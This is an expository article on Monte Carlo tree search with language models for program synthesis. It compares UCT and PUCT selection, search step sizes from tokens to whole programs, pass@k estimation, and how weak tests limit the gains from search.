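# Monte Carlo tree search with language models for program synthesis, and whether it produces step-changes in capability

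## Program synthesis, language models and Monte Carlo tree search

Program synthesis means automatically writing a computer program from a description of what it should do. The description can be an English sentence, a few example inputs and outputs, a set of tests, or a formal specification. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the 1960s, and for decades they made the most progress in very small programming languages. That changed around 2021, when large language models began to write working Python from plain descriptions. These models are neural networks that have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

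Since 2023, researchers have paired language models with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method for focusing computation on the most promising branches of a large tree of choices. The model proposes code, a computer runs it, and the results determine which proposals the model extends or revises. MCTS comes from game playing. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that combined it with neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. This success led to the idea that search could also bring a step-change in programming, meaning a gain much larger than the previous trend predicted, over a short time or from a small change in resources. Models can already do a lot without search, which affects how much search can add.

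### The space of programs

A language model writes a program as a sequence of tokens, which are word fragments, symbols and white space from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. A sequence of 100 tokens is only about ten lines of code, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, such sequences. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and no amount of hardware could check them one by one.

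The space becomes manageable because the model does not treat all tokens as equally likely. Given the description and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole program is the product of these:

P(program | description) = P(t₁ | description) × P(t₂ | description, t₁) × P(t₃ | description, t₁, t₂) × …

After "for i in", a language model gives only a few tokens a substantial probability. *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits its tree search to the three most likely tokens at each step. That leaves 3^100 sequences of 100 tokens, about 5 × 10^47. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of positions in chess at 10^47, so the comparison with board games becomes reasonable. However, if the right token at some step ranks fourth, a search over the top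 three will not find it.

The usual name for these probabilities, as they stand before any search has run, is the prior.

### Repeated sampling, pass@k and tests

The simplest way to use a prior is repeated sampling, or best-of-N, which means drawing many independent programs and then choosing among them. If a single draw is correct with probability p, then at least one of k draws is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises quickly with k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three problems that Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, solved in a single draw with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten draws on the problem at 0.17 give an 84% chance of at least one correct program, and a hundred draws on the problem at 0.005 give a 39% chance.

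Those problems come from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python exercises with an average of 7.7 tests each. On the whole set, Codex solved 28.8% with one draw per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The measure here is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs is correct (some writers prefer the word coverage). Drawing exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number m, 200 in their case, counted the r correct ones, and averaged the following over all problems:

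pass@k = 1 − C(m − r, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, so the fraction is the share of k-sized sets that contain no correct program. Suppose 2 programs out of 10 are correct and k is 5. There are 252 sets of five, and 56 of them contain neither correct program, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 0.67, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a system for writing code in several languages, still uses the estimator based on C(a, b).

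Pass@k overstates a model's ability in one respect. It counts a problem as solved if any of the sampled programs is correct, which assumes a perfect judge who can pick that program out. Chen and colleagues compared ways of picking, using a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions. The model solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample. With a hundred samples, it solved 77.5% when the tests picked the program, but 44.5% when the researchers picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Picking without the tests therefore kept only about a sixth of the gain from sampling. A verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects a candidate program, can help a great deal even without tree search.

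In most experiments the verifier is a set of tests, divided into public and hidden tests. The search may run the public tests while it works. The hidden tests, which Zhang and colleagues call "private", are used only to judge the final program. Without this split, a program could score perfectly by memorising the expected outputs. APPS, a large collection of coding problems, did not have the split, so Zhang and colleagues divided each problem's tests evenly between public and private.

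Hidden tests can also accept wrong programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a dataset of contest problems with many false positives, meaning wrong programs that pass every test. Generating extra tests and dropping problems that still had too few cut the false positive rate from 62% to 4%. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports the same weakness in HumanEval, where using 80 times as many tests lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. The larger fall at 100 draws makes sense because every extra draw is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Any method that optimizes more strongly for passing the tests runs the same risk.

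### The four steps of the search

Repeated sampling draws every program from the same distribution regardless of earlier results, whereas MCTS uses the results so far to choose which part of the search space to explore next.

Monte Carlo tree search took shape in 2006, in computer Go. Chess programs look ahead and score the positions they reach with a hand-written formula. This had failed in Go because nobody could write a good enough formula. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom scored a position by playing random games from it to the end and averaging the results. He built the search tree from these games, choosing moves more often if they had done well in earlier games.

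Each node in the tree is a state of the search, such as a board position or, for code, the task description plus the program written so far. An action is a step from one node to the next. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and the model generates three ways to begin: sort the list, scan it once while tracking the two largest values, or delete the maximum and then find the maximum of what remains. Each leads to a child of the root node.

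1. Selection. Starting from the root, follow the branch that a selection rule rates highest, and keep going until you reach a node with no children yet.
2. Expansion. Add children to that node. For code, the language model supplies them.
3. Evaluation. Estimate how good the new node will prove. The classic way is a rollout: finish the game with random moves, or let the model finish the program, and see how it turns out. For a program, that can mean the share of public tests it passes.
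4. Backpropagation. Carry the result back up to the root, adding one visit to every node on the path and updating each node's value estimate.

When the budget runs out, a game-playing program plays the move ranked best at the root, but a program synthesiser can return the best program found during the search.

In his work on Go, Coulom warned against permanently cutting off a branch after a few poor results, because a move can look bad until the search finds the strong follow-up. His program, Crazy Stone, reduced the effort spent on a weak move but never to zero. The same caution applies to code, since a half-finished program often fails every test until the last missing line is added.

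He also found that the method of passing results up the tree affects how accurately positions are valued. Averaging undervalues a good move because the average includes all the poor continuations the search tried beneath it. Taking the maximum overvalues moves when there are few simulations, since the best-looking move is often just the luckiest. At 128 simulations on a small 9×9 board, averaging underestimated positions by about 3 points and taking the maximum overestimated them by 37. With many thousands of simulations, the maximum became the more accurate of the two. Zhang and colleagues use the maximum for code, which seems reasonable because a program's test results do not normally depend on luck and only one program needs to pass.

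### Choosing a branch: UCT and PUCT

The selection rule does most of the work, and Coulom's own was partly a product of trial and error. The standard one came from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, also in 2006. They treated every node as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best so far, but also has to try the others often enough to be sure that an early run of bad luck has not hidden a better one. Statisticians already had a good rule for this problem, UCB1, under which the total loss from playing the wrong machines grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. Kocsis and Szepesvári applied it at every node of a tree and named the result UCT. In the form that Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, give for language models, the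 search picks the child with the highest value of

Q + c·√(ln N / n)

where Q is the child's mean score so far, N is the number of visits to the parent node, n is the number of visits to the child, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for neglect. It shrinks each time the search visits the child and creeps up while the search is elsewhere.

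Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for problems of bounded length, the probability that UCT chooses a wrong first action falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. But on artificial game trees with B moves per position and a depth of D moves, UCT needed on the order of B^(D/2) rounds to settle on the right move. The formula may not carry over to code, which is not a two-player game, but if it did, three options at each of 100 steps would require 3^50, or roughly 7 × 10^23, rounds. Practical searches run far too few rounds for the guarantee to be useful.

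Kocsis and Szepesvári also pointed out how much there is to gain from ignoring bad options early: if a search can rule out half the actions at every level, the work falls by a factor of 2^D. A prior offers a way to do that. PUCT is the rule that builds it in, and Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on the program AlphaGo Zero, use this version:

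Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

P is the prior probability of the action that leads to the child, and the other symbols have the same meanings as before. If the search has never visited a child, n is zero and the UCT bonus is infinite, so the search has to try every child once before it can compare them. This is infeasible with 50,000 possible tokens. The PUCT bonus stays finite when n is zero, so the search can leave unlikely children until later.

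Take the second-largest-number task again, with c = 1 and invented figures. The search has visited the root's three children 10 times in all.

| Child | Mean score Q | Visits n | Prior P | UCT | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the list | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Scan once | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.57 | 0.82 |
| Delete the maximum | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.31 |

For sorting, UCT gives 0.6 + √(2.30/6) = 1.22 and PUCT gives 0.6 + 0.6 × 3.16/7 = 0.87. UCT selects the single scan, which has scored nearly as well as sorting with a third as many visits. It also ranks deleting the maximum above sorting, although deleting the maximum has scored worst so far. PUCT returns to sorting because the model gave it the highest prior probability.

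The language model therefore influences a PUCT search twice, first by determining which children exist and then by affecting which of them are visited. The second effect is mild in this example. The prior multiplies only the bonus, not the score, so if two more visits to sorting leave its mean at 0.6, the single scan overtakes it, 0.85 to 0.83. The effect is much stronger when the prior is very low. If an untried child has a prior of 0.01 and a starting score of zero, and its sibling keeps averaging 0.6, the search will not try that child until the parent has had more than 3,600 visits. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 to 64 rollouts as typical for code generation. With so few rollouts, the search effectively ignores any approach the model rates as very unlikely.

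That would matter less if the model's probabilities were a good guide to which programs work, but there is little evidence that they are. *Scattered Forest Search* (2024) compares UCT and PUCT on HumanEval, using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, to search over whole programs. (Its version of PUCT keeps a logarithm under the square root.) An ordinary tree search solved 75.6% of the problems with UCT and 73.8% with PUCT. The paper's own method, which prompts the model for more varied programs, solved 82.5% and 78.8%. These gaps are about three and six problems, too few to show that PUCT is worse, but the prior did not help. The paper's explanation is that models are trained to predict the next token, and a likely sequence of tokens isn't necessarily a correct program. The experiment used one old model on easy problems, but it fits the Codex result, where picking programs by log-probability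 recovered little of what the tests could find.

### From board games to code

In Go and chess the prior was an excellent guide because it had been trained on the results of the search itself. The AlphaGo programs that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol had a policy network, which proposes moves, and a separate value network, which judges positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines the two in one network that takes a position and returns move probabilities p and an expected result v. The search uses p as its prior and averages v to get Q, with no rollouts. After many rounds of search, the visit counts at the root form a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because lookahead has corrected it. AlphaZero plays itself using π, and training then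 moves p towards π and v towards z, the actual result of the game, by reducing (z − v)² − π·log p plus a penalty on large weights. The improved network then guides the next search. Starting from random play, the program overtook Stockfish, a champion chess engine, after four hours of training. The finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, while examining 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Search also helped during play, and AlphaGo Zero was far stronger with it than with its network alone.

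Small programming languages are the closest thing in code to a board game, and people tried tree search on them well before language models could write Python. Coulom mentions an earlier Monte Carlo method by Juillé for optimising sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. Zhang and colleagues list uses of MCTS for assembly code, for translating Java bytecode and for planning robot actions. *Neural-Guided Symbolic Regression with Asymptotic Constraints* (2019) already uses most of the AlphaGo method, with a neural network supplying the prior and a variant of PUCT choosing which grammar rule to apply next as the search builds a mathematical formula. All of these problems had a short list of legal steps, which kept the tree small enough to search.

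Writing programs in a general-purpose language like Python differs from playing board games in several ways. There is only one player, which simplifies the search because there are no opponent's replies to consider, but it also removes self-play, which gave AlphaZero an endless supply of well-matched practice. There are also far more possible steps. AlphaGo Zero's network chooses among 362 moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. If a step is a whole line or a whole program, there are too many options to list.

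A partial program also has no natural score. A Go position in the middle of a game is legal, and AlphaGo Zero's network learned to judge such positions from millions of finished games, but half a Python function usually will not run. Zhang and colleagues give every partial program a reward of zero and have the model complete it before they run any tests, which brings back the rollouts that AlphaZero had dropped. Even a finished program is harder to judge than a finished game, because tests check only the cases that somebody thought to include, while the rules of Go determine the winner.

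Program synthesis still looks like one of the better places to try tree search, because running tests takes little compute and is far more reliable than a model's own evaluation. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues lists program synthesis and mathematics as fields where researchers routinely report gains of 10 to 40% from MCTS methods over greedy decoding, which means taking the model's single most likely answer. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, however, since Codex more than doubled its HumanEval score with a hundred independent samples and without tree search.

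## What the tree searches over, from tokens to whole programs

In chess and Go, the rules determine what counts as one step of the search, but code has no natural unit. For the second-largest-number task, an action could add a token such as "return", a line that sorts the list, or a sentence of a plan, such as "sort the list, then skip duplicates". It could also replace a complete program with a revised one. In a large project, it could open a file or edit a function. The choice determines how deep the tree becomes, how many children a node can have, and how much the language model writes between search decisions.

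Researchers tried all of these sizes between 2023 and 2025. Newer models have since overtaken the models and benchmarks in those experiments, so the scores are out of date, but they are still useful for comparing methods within the same experiment.

### Tokens

The smallest step is one token, which is also the step that the language model itself takes. Zhang and colleagues named their 2023 method planning-guided transformer decoding, or PG-TD. (A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models, and decoding means turning its probabilities into text.) It adapts the four steps of the search as follows:

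1. Selection. Use PUCT, with a logarithm under the square root and slightly more exploration as a node collects visits.
2. Expansion. Add a child for each of the model's three most likely next tokens.
3. Evaluation. Let the model finish the program from the selected node by beam search, which extends several likely texts in parallel and keeps the best few at each token. By default PG-TD keeps only one, which amounts to always taking the most likely next token. The reward is the share of public tests that the finished program passes.
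4. Backpropagation. Give every node on the path the larger of its old value and the new reward.

Without caching, this procedure would repeat a lot of work. Suppose the most likely completion of "a," is a program that begins "a, b = 0, 1". When the search later moves down to "a, b", the most likely completion is that same program. PG-TD therefore keeps a cache of finished programs and reuses any that begins with the tokens of the current node. A second cache stores the lists of likely next tokens computed during beam search, which the expansion step also needs. On 100 problems, the two caches together cut the running time from 2,206 seconds to 1,312. The cache of finished programs alone cut it to 1,431.

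PG-TD's tree search produces a new program only when it departs from the model's first choice at some point, so the method is essentially a way of deciding where to depart.

Zhang and colleagues tested it with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two small models with extra training on APPS. They mainly compared it with sampling and filtering, a form of repeated sampling that uses the public tests to choose the final program. Each method could generate 256 programs per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the final program passed every hidden test.

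| Benchmark | GPT-2, PG-TD | GPT-2, sampling | GPT-Neo, PG-TD | GPT-Neo, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 13.1 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| APPS, interview | 6.1 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| APPS, competition | 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| CodeContests | 4.85 | 3.64 | 4.85 | 4.24 |

PG-TD's tree search lost or tied on the easiest problems and won narrowly on the others. On the 165 problems in CodeContests, it solved eight (4.85%) against six (3.64%). It had a clearer lead in the share of hidden tests passed, with 24.1% against 20.4% on CodeContests with GPT-2. The search optimizes something close to that share, but a program must pass every test to be correct.

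With 512 programs per problem, sampling overtook PG-TD on the interview problems with both models, although PG-TD stayed ahead on the competition problems and CodeContests. One reason may be that PG-TD's programs lack variety. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most likely completion with a random draw, the search solved slightly fewer introductory problems at 128 programs (13.8% against 14.4%) but more at 512 (17.2% against 15.6%). Always taking the most likely completion seems to work well only when the search generates few programs. Adding less likely tokens as children did not help.

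PG-TD needs tests, but not many. On 500 introductory problems, beam search without tests solved 4.2%, while PG-TD solved 7.4% with one public test, 13.4% with three and 14.8% with about ten.

Zhang and colleagues also tried distilling the search, which means training a model on what a search found so that it does better without searching. They ran PG-TD on the APPS training problems, kept the programs that passed more than 80% of the tests, and used them as extra training data for a model with 2.7 billion parameters. With ordinary beam search, the model solved 6.7% of introductory problems before this training and 7.9% after it. But training on programs from sampling and filtering also gave 7.9%. Training on PG-TD's programs did better only on the share of tests passed, which rose from 14.3% to 16.5%, compared with 15.2% after training on the sampled programs.

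*Seed-CTS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tried token-level search again with stronger models, giving each node five children and passing back the average reward instead of the maximum. The models were tested on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, 151 of which are labelled hard. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 5.4% of the hard problems in one draw and 19.7% in at least one of 100 draws. With 64 rollouts of tree search, it solved 30.5%. Prompting it to write a plan before the code raised this to 35.1%, close to the 36.6% that o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, achieved in a single attempt.

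Those 64 rollouts took about 240 programs per problem, so 100 draws is too small a baseline. The results at smaller budgets are better evidence. The search scored 21.2% with an average of 68 programs and 27.8% with 122. That would be a real advantage over repeated sampling if the search used only the public tests, which is unclear. Wang and colleagues write that they normally validate programs on the public tests, but their reward formulas use the full set, which includes the private ones. If the private tests guided the search, its score is an upper bound on what it could achieve in a contest.

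To test how much the tree contributes beyond the model's own writing, they put the best opening that the search had found for each problem in the prompt of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and sampled programs in the ordinary way. Pass@1 rose by 25.5% in relative terms and pass@100 by 19%. A good opening evidently helps, though the search had chosen these openings using tests on the same problems.

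It makes sense that a token tree has its effect at the opening. If each round expands one node, the tree gets at most one token deeper per round, so after 64 rounds the search has chosen at most the first 64 tokens, or about six lines of code. The model has written the rest unaided. When the model writes a plan first, those 64 tokens fall mostly within the plan. The *Seed-CTS* search with planning was therefore probably choosing between the first few sentences of different plans, even though it officially searched over tokens.

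### Lines

A line of code is about ten tokens, so a tree with one line per step is about a tenth as deep as a tree with one token per step. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Token to Line*, chose the line as their unit after examining attention, the weights that determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token when it generates the next one. They found that attention peaked at the ends of lines, and inferred that the last token of a line summarizes it for later tokens. This pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't show where correct programs start to differ from incorrect ones.

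In their method, LSR-MCTS, each node has a line of its own, the lines above it, and a provisional remainder that the model writes so that the tests can run. A node gets up to three ordinary children. If a child passes less than half of the tests, the model tries to correct it, and the corrected version joins the tree as an extra child. Lu and colleagues tested the step size and the correction separately, with 100 rollouts each. These are the pass@1 scores:

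| Method | GPT-4, HumanEval | GPT-4, CodeContests | CodeLlama-7B, CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (PG-TD) | 89.3 | 14.7 | 8.9 |
| Tokens with correction | 89.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Lines | 89.7 | 15.2 | 9.2 |
| Lines with correction | 90.6 | 16.2 | 9.8 |

Searching over lines did slightly better than searching over tokens, and with GPT-4 the correction helped more at the line level. A correction often changes several parts of a program at once, but a token node can preserve only one token of the correction. Still, the gap between the top and bottom rows on HumanEval is about two problems. The same number of rollouts can also take different amounts of compute. LSR-MCTS can generate three programs and three corrections per rollout, whereas PG-TD generates at most one program. The extra programs could account for the whole difference.

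The search can also use intermediate steps other than lines. In VerMCTS, a method for writing formally verified programs, the model keeps writing until the verifier can accept or reject the code so far, so steps vary in length.

### Written plans

A search over tokens or lines of code spends much of its effort on different ways of writing the same idea. *RethinkMCTS* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) searches over the ideas instead. Each action adds a thought of one or two sentences, and each node holds the problem and all the thoughts on the path to it. If the task is to find the second-largest number in a list, the first thought might be to scan the list once, and the next to ignore values equal to the current maximum.

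At each expansion, the model proposes up to three thoughts and scores how reasonable each one is. These scores replace token probabilities as the prior in the PUCT rule. To evaluate a node, the model writes a complete program that follows the thoughts, and the search runs it on the public tests. If the program passes all of them, the model also estimates whether the program is correct, and this estimate makes up a fifth of the reward.

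When a program fails a test, the system splits it into blocks that run from start to finish without branching, runs them on that test, and records the variables before and after each block. The model then judges which blocks are wrong and uses this written feedback to replace the latest thought with a better one, a step Li and colleagues call "rethink". It then writes the program again. The system doesn't change earlier thoughts, because the values of their nodes already include the results of everything beneath them.

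They ran it with 16 rollouts on the first 100 APPS problems at each difficulty level. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, it solved 59 introductory, 49 interview and 28 competition problems. Sixteen independent samples solved 47, 41 and 21, and PG-TD solved 47, 43 and 23. With the older GPT-3.5, the search and the samples both solved 45 introductory problems, but the search solved 38 interview and 13 competition problems, compared with 34 and 9 for the samples.

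Li and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | GPT-3.5, HumanEval | GPT-3.5, APPS intro. | GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | GPT-4o-mini, APPS intro. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.1 | 45 | 94.5 | 59 |
| No self-evaluation | 85.9 | 43 | 92.7 | 57 |
| No block analysis | 86.6 | 44 | 92.7 | 57 |
| No written feedback | 85.4 | 39 | 91.5 | 53 |
| No rethink step | 87.2 | 41 | 92.7 | 52 |

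The written feedback and the rethink step were the most valuable parts on APPS. Replacing a faulty thought also worked better than keeping it and adding a note about the error, as several earlier methods do to learn from failures. GPT-4o-mini solved 59 introductory problems with replacement and 54 with notes. Adding notes also used about a quarter more tokens, because every later prompt had to include them.

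Another baseline in *RethinkMCTS*, Tree of Thoughts, raises doubt about whether MCTS itself helps. It also searches over written plans, but level by level, without visit counts or a selection rule like PUCT. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 52 introductory problems and 92.7% of HumanEval, the same scores as *RethinkMCTS* without the rethink step. For this model, the gain seems to come from planning in words and repairing the plan after a failed test. With GPT-3.5, MCTS without the rethink step beat Tree of Thoughts by 41 to 38 on the introductory problems and by 87.2% to 76.2% on HumanEval, so the selection rule may matter more for a weaker model.

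The repairs are expensive. With 16 rollouts for each method, the full method cost 2.9 cents per introductory APPS problem, compared with 0.7 cents for PG-TD. It used about 123,000 input tokens and 18,000 output tokens per problem, while PG-TD used 28,000 and 5,000.

Li and colleagues also ran MCTS over thoughts, tokens, lines and whole programs, with 16 rollouts each. With GPT-3.5, thoughts did best and tokens came second, ahead of lines and whole programs. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that lines did better than tokens. The different budgets may explain this. A line-level search with 100 rollouts and several programs per rollout can build a useful tree, while one with 16 rollouts is limited to a few opening lines. Li and colleagues similarly say that with so few rounds, a token-level search constrains the rest of the program less. At that budget, it is not very different from sampling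 16 programs with varied openings.

### Whole programs

If every node is a complete program, an action revises the program or writes a new one. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues calls these "terminal-state" nodes and points out that the tree then represents a collection of candidates linked by revisions, rather than the writing of one program from start to finish. The aim is to find the best node instead of the best path. Every node can be run, so there is no need to score partial programs. Scattered Forest Search and APRMCTS both work this way, with APRMCTS searching over whole patches to repair software bugs.

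Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, combine revision with writing in steps. They wanted Python programs that simulate an environment, such as a simple video game or a walking robot, so that another program could plan inside the simulation. Programs like these are long, and one wrong rule can spoil the plan. In their method, GIF-MCTS, each node holds a complete program in two parts. The first part is a settled opening that grows by two lines per step, and the second is one possible completion. Three kinds of action lead to a child:

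- Generate keeps the opening and has the model write a new completion.
- Improve shows the model the whole program with an input that it handles wrongly, and asks for a better version.
- Fix applies only to programs that crash. It shows the model the error message and asks for a repair.

A program with sound logic can crash and score zero because of one typing mistake, and the search would then abandon it. GIF-MCTS instead gives a crashed program a temporary value of 0.99, which practically guarantees an attempt at a fix. The value falls after each failed attempt and reaches zero after three.

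A node can also have any number of children, since the model can always write another completion. To keep the tree from growing wider without growing deeper, Dainese and colleagues change the UCT bonus to C·√(ln N / (m + 1)), where m is the number of children that the same kind of action has produced at that node. The bonus for generating another completion therefore shrinks as m grows.

On the 1,000 competition problems in APPS, GIF-MCTS solved 28.3% with 20 programs per problem from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. All the unit tests contributed to the reward, so the right baseline is pass@20, the share of problems solved by at least one of 20 independent programs, which was 23.2%. WorldCoder, which revises complete programs without building a tree, solved 25.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the lead over independent sampling is fairly convincing.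 The lead over WorldCoder is less convincing, but that comparison is the better test of whether the tree itself helps.

On the harder simulation tasks, such as walking robots, the full method predicted 38% of the environment's behaviour correctly. Accuracy fell to 21% without the fix action, 25% without generate and 34% without improve. With Llama 3, improve made up 35% of all actions on these tasks but only 5% of those on the path to the best program. The trees reached an average depth of about 11, but the best program was usually about three steps from the root, so much of the deeper search was refining programs that did not get better. With GPT-4 Turbo on the easier tasks, every step on the best path was a generate action.

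### Actions in a code repository

Most programming means changing existing software. A coding agent that does this is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that sets the model's prompts and tools and handles its outputs. The agent looks through the files, forms a plan, edits some code and runs it. In 2024, most agents did this in one continuous sequence.

*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) turned the agent's sequence of actions into a tree. Each node is a state of the repository, and each action searches the code, makes a plan or edits a file. A language model rates how promising each state is, and the agent can return to an earlier state if an approach stops working. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues from GitHub projects, this raised the share of issues solved by an average of 23% across five models. That is a relative increase, so an agent that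 had solved 20% of the issues would now solve about 25%.

Going back is harder in a repository than in a text, because running a program can install packages, start processes and change a database, and a search that returns to an earlier node has to undo all of it. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* argues that tree search is often unsuitable for this reason. Agents typically work inside Docker containers, isolated software environments whose intermediate states are difficult to save and restore. The paper uses two simpler methods, both guided by a trained value estimate. One looks a single step ahead when choosing the next action, and the other runs several complete attempts and picks the best. Together they doubled the average success rate of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, to 40.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a different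 selection of issues from the same source. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) also avoids a tree. It draws many complete attempts at each issue, and in each one the model develops a test script along with its edit.

Agents with stronger models have since scored well above the 2024 results on SWE-bench Lite without tree search. One reason may be that an agent working in a single sequence can read the error message and edit the file again, which gives it some of the benefit of backtracking without a stored tree.

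### The cost of each step size

Smaller steps make the tree deeper. A program of 300 tokens might have about 30 lines and follow a plan of four thoughts. If every node has three children, a complete tree has 3^300 leaves when each step is a token, 3^30 when it is a line, and only 81 when it is a thought. A search with a hundred rollouts could visit every leaf of the tree of thoughts. But three thoughts are a tiny sample of what the model could have written, whereas the three most likely tokens often cover nearly all of the probability. A tree with larger steps is therefore easier to search but more likely to lack the right step.

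A simple model makes this trade-off more precise. Suppose that one draw of a whole program is correct with probability p, that the program divides into D equally difficult steps, and that the tests reveal immediately whether a step is right. Each step is then right with probability p^(1/D), so it takes an average of p^(−1/D) draws. The whole program takes

D × p^(−1/D)

draws, and each draw includes completing the program and running the tests. With invented values of p for an easy problem and a hard one, the formula gives:

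| Step | D | Leaves with three children | Draws if p = 0.1 | Draws if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 300 | about 10^143 | 302 | 307 |
| Line | 30 | about 2 × 10^14 | 32 | 38 |
| Thought | 4 | 81 | 7 | 22 |
| Whole program | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |

The search uses the least compute when D is ln(1/p), which is about two steps for the easy problem and seven for the hard one. The best number of steps therefore grows slowly with difficulty and is much closer to the length of a short plan than to that of a token sequence. On the easy problem, drawing whole programs takes less compute than searching line by line. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose tree search did worst on introductory problems.

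The model overstates the benefit of tree search by assuming that tests reveal whether a single step is right. They rarely do, because the score of an unfinished program also depends on how the language model happened to finish it. If the scores carried no information about the steps, the hard problem would need about 1,000 draws at any step size. In other ways, the model understates what search can do. PG-TD's cache lets it follow the language model's first choice without extra computation, so a token search needs more computation only when it departs from that choice. Searches over whole programs can also learn from a failed attempt, whereas the last row of the table assumes that every draw starts afresh.

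The number of model calls per rollout also depends on the method. PG-TD can often complete a rollout without generating a new program. *Seed-CTS* generated about four or five programs per rollout, and LSR-MCTS can generate six. *RethinkMCTS* adds calls to propose thoughts, analyse blocks and repair the plan.

By 2026, practice had moved towards larger steps. For code generation, Wei and colleagues list complete candidates as the typical nodes, a block or a function as the typical unit, and the maximum as the value to pass back. Their two examples, PG-TD and *RethinkMCTS*, search over tokens and thoughts respectively, so the list is better read as advice than as a description of what researchers use. The advice suits current models, which rarely go wrong over a single token and can use error messages. Larger steps are also more practical with commercial models, because a token search needs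 next-token probabilities, which companies do not always provide, while a search over plans or programs needs only the text.

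## How candidate programs are scored

A tree search depends on its value estimates, which guide how it divides its compute among candidates and usually determine which program it returns. Some software has a natural score, such as the prediction error of a scientific model, but most programs are either correct or incorrect, and the search has to rely on an estimate of whether a candidate is correct.

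Random noise in a node's estimated score averages out over repeated visits, but more searching doesn't correct a score that is wrong in the same way every time. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list, and none of the public tests contains a repeated number. One program sorts the list and returns the second item from the end, while another removes duplicates first. Given [5, 5, 3], the program that only sorts returns 5, and the one that removes duplicates correctly returns 3. Both pass every public test, so the test results give no basis for preferring the correct program.

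### Tests that accept wrong programs

Even a low rate of false acceptance does a lot of damage when correct programs are rare. Suppose that 5% of a model's samples are correct, and that the tests accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, all 50 correct programs pass, but so do about 47.5 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 50/97.5, or about 51%, of the accepted programs are correct. In general, the share is

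p / (p + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of samples that are correct and f is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. The number of samples does not appear in the formula. Drawing more programs makes it more likely that one of them passes, but not that the one that passes is correct. If you keep the first program that passes, these are your chances of ending up with a correct one:

| Draws | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 5% of wrong programs |
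|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 51% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 51% |

The same tests are much less reliable on a very hard problem than on an easy one. If half of the samples are correct, 95% of the accepted programs are correct, but if one sample in 200 is correct, only 9% of the accepted programs are.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) looked for this ceiling in real models. They accepted or rejected programs using the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, a similar benchmark, then checked the accepted programs against much larger sets of tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For many of the weaker models, even an unlimited number of draws could not match a single draw from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model for much of 2024.

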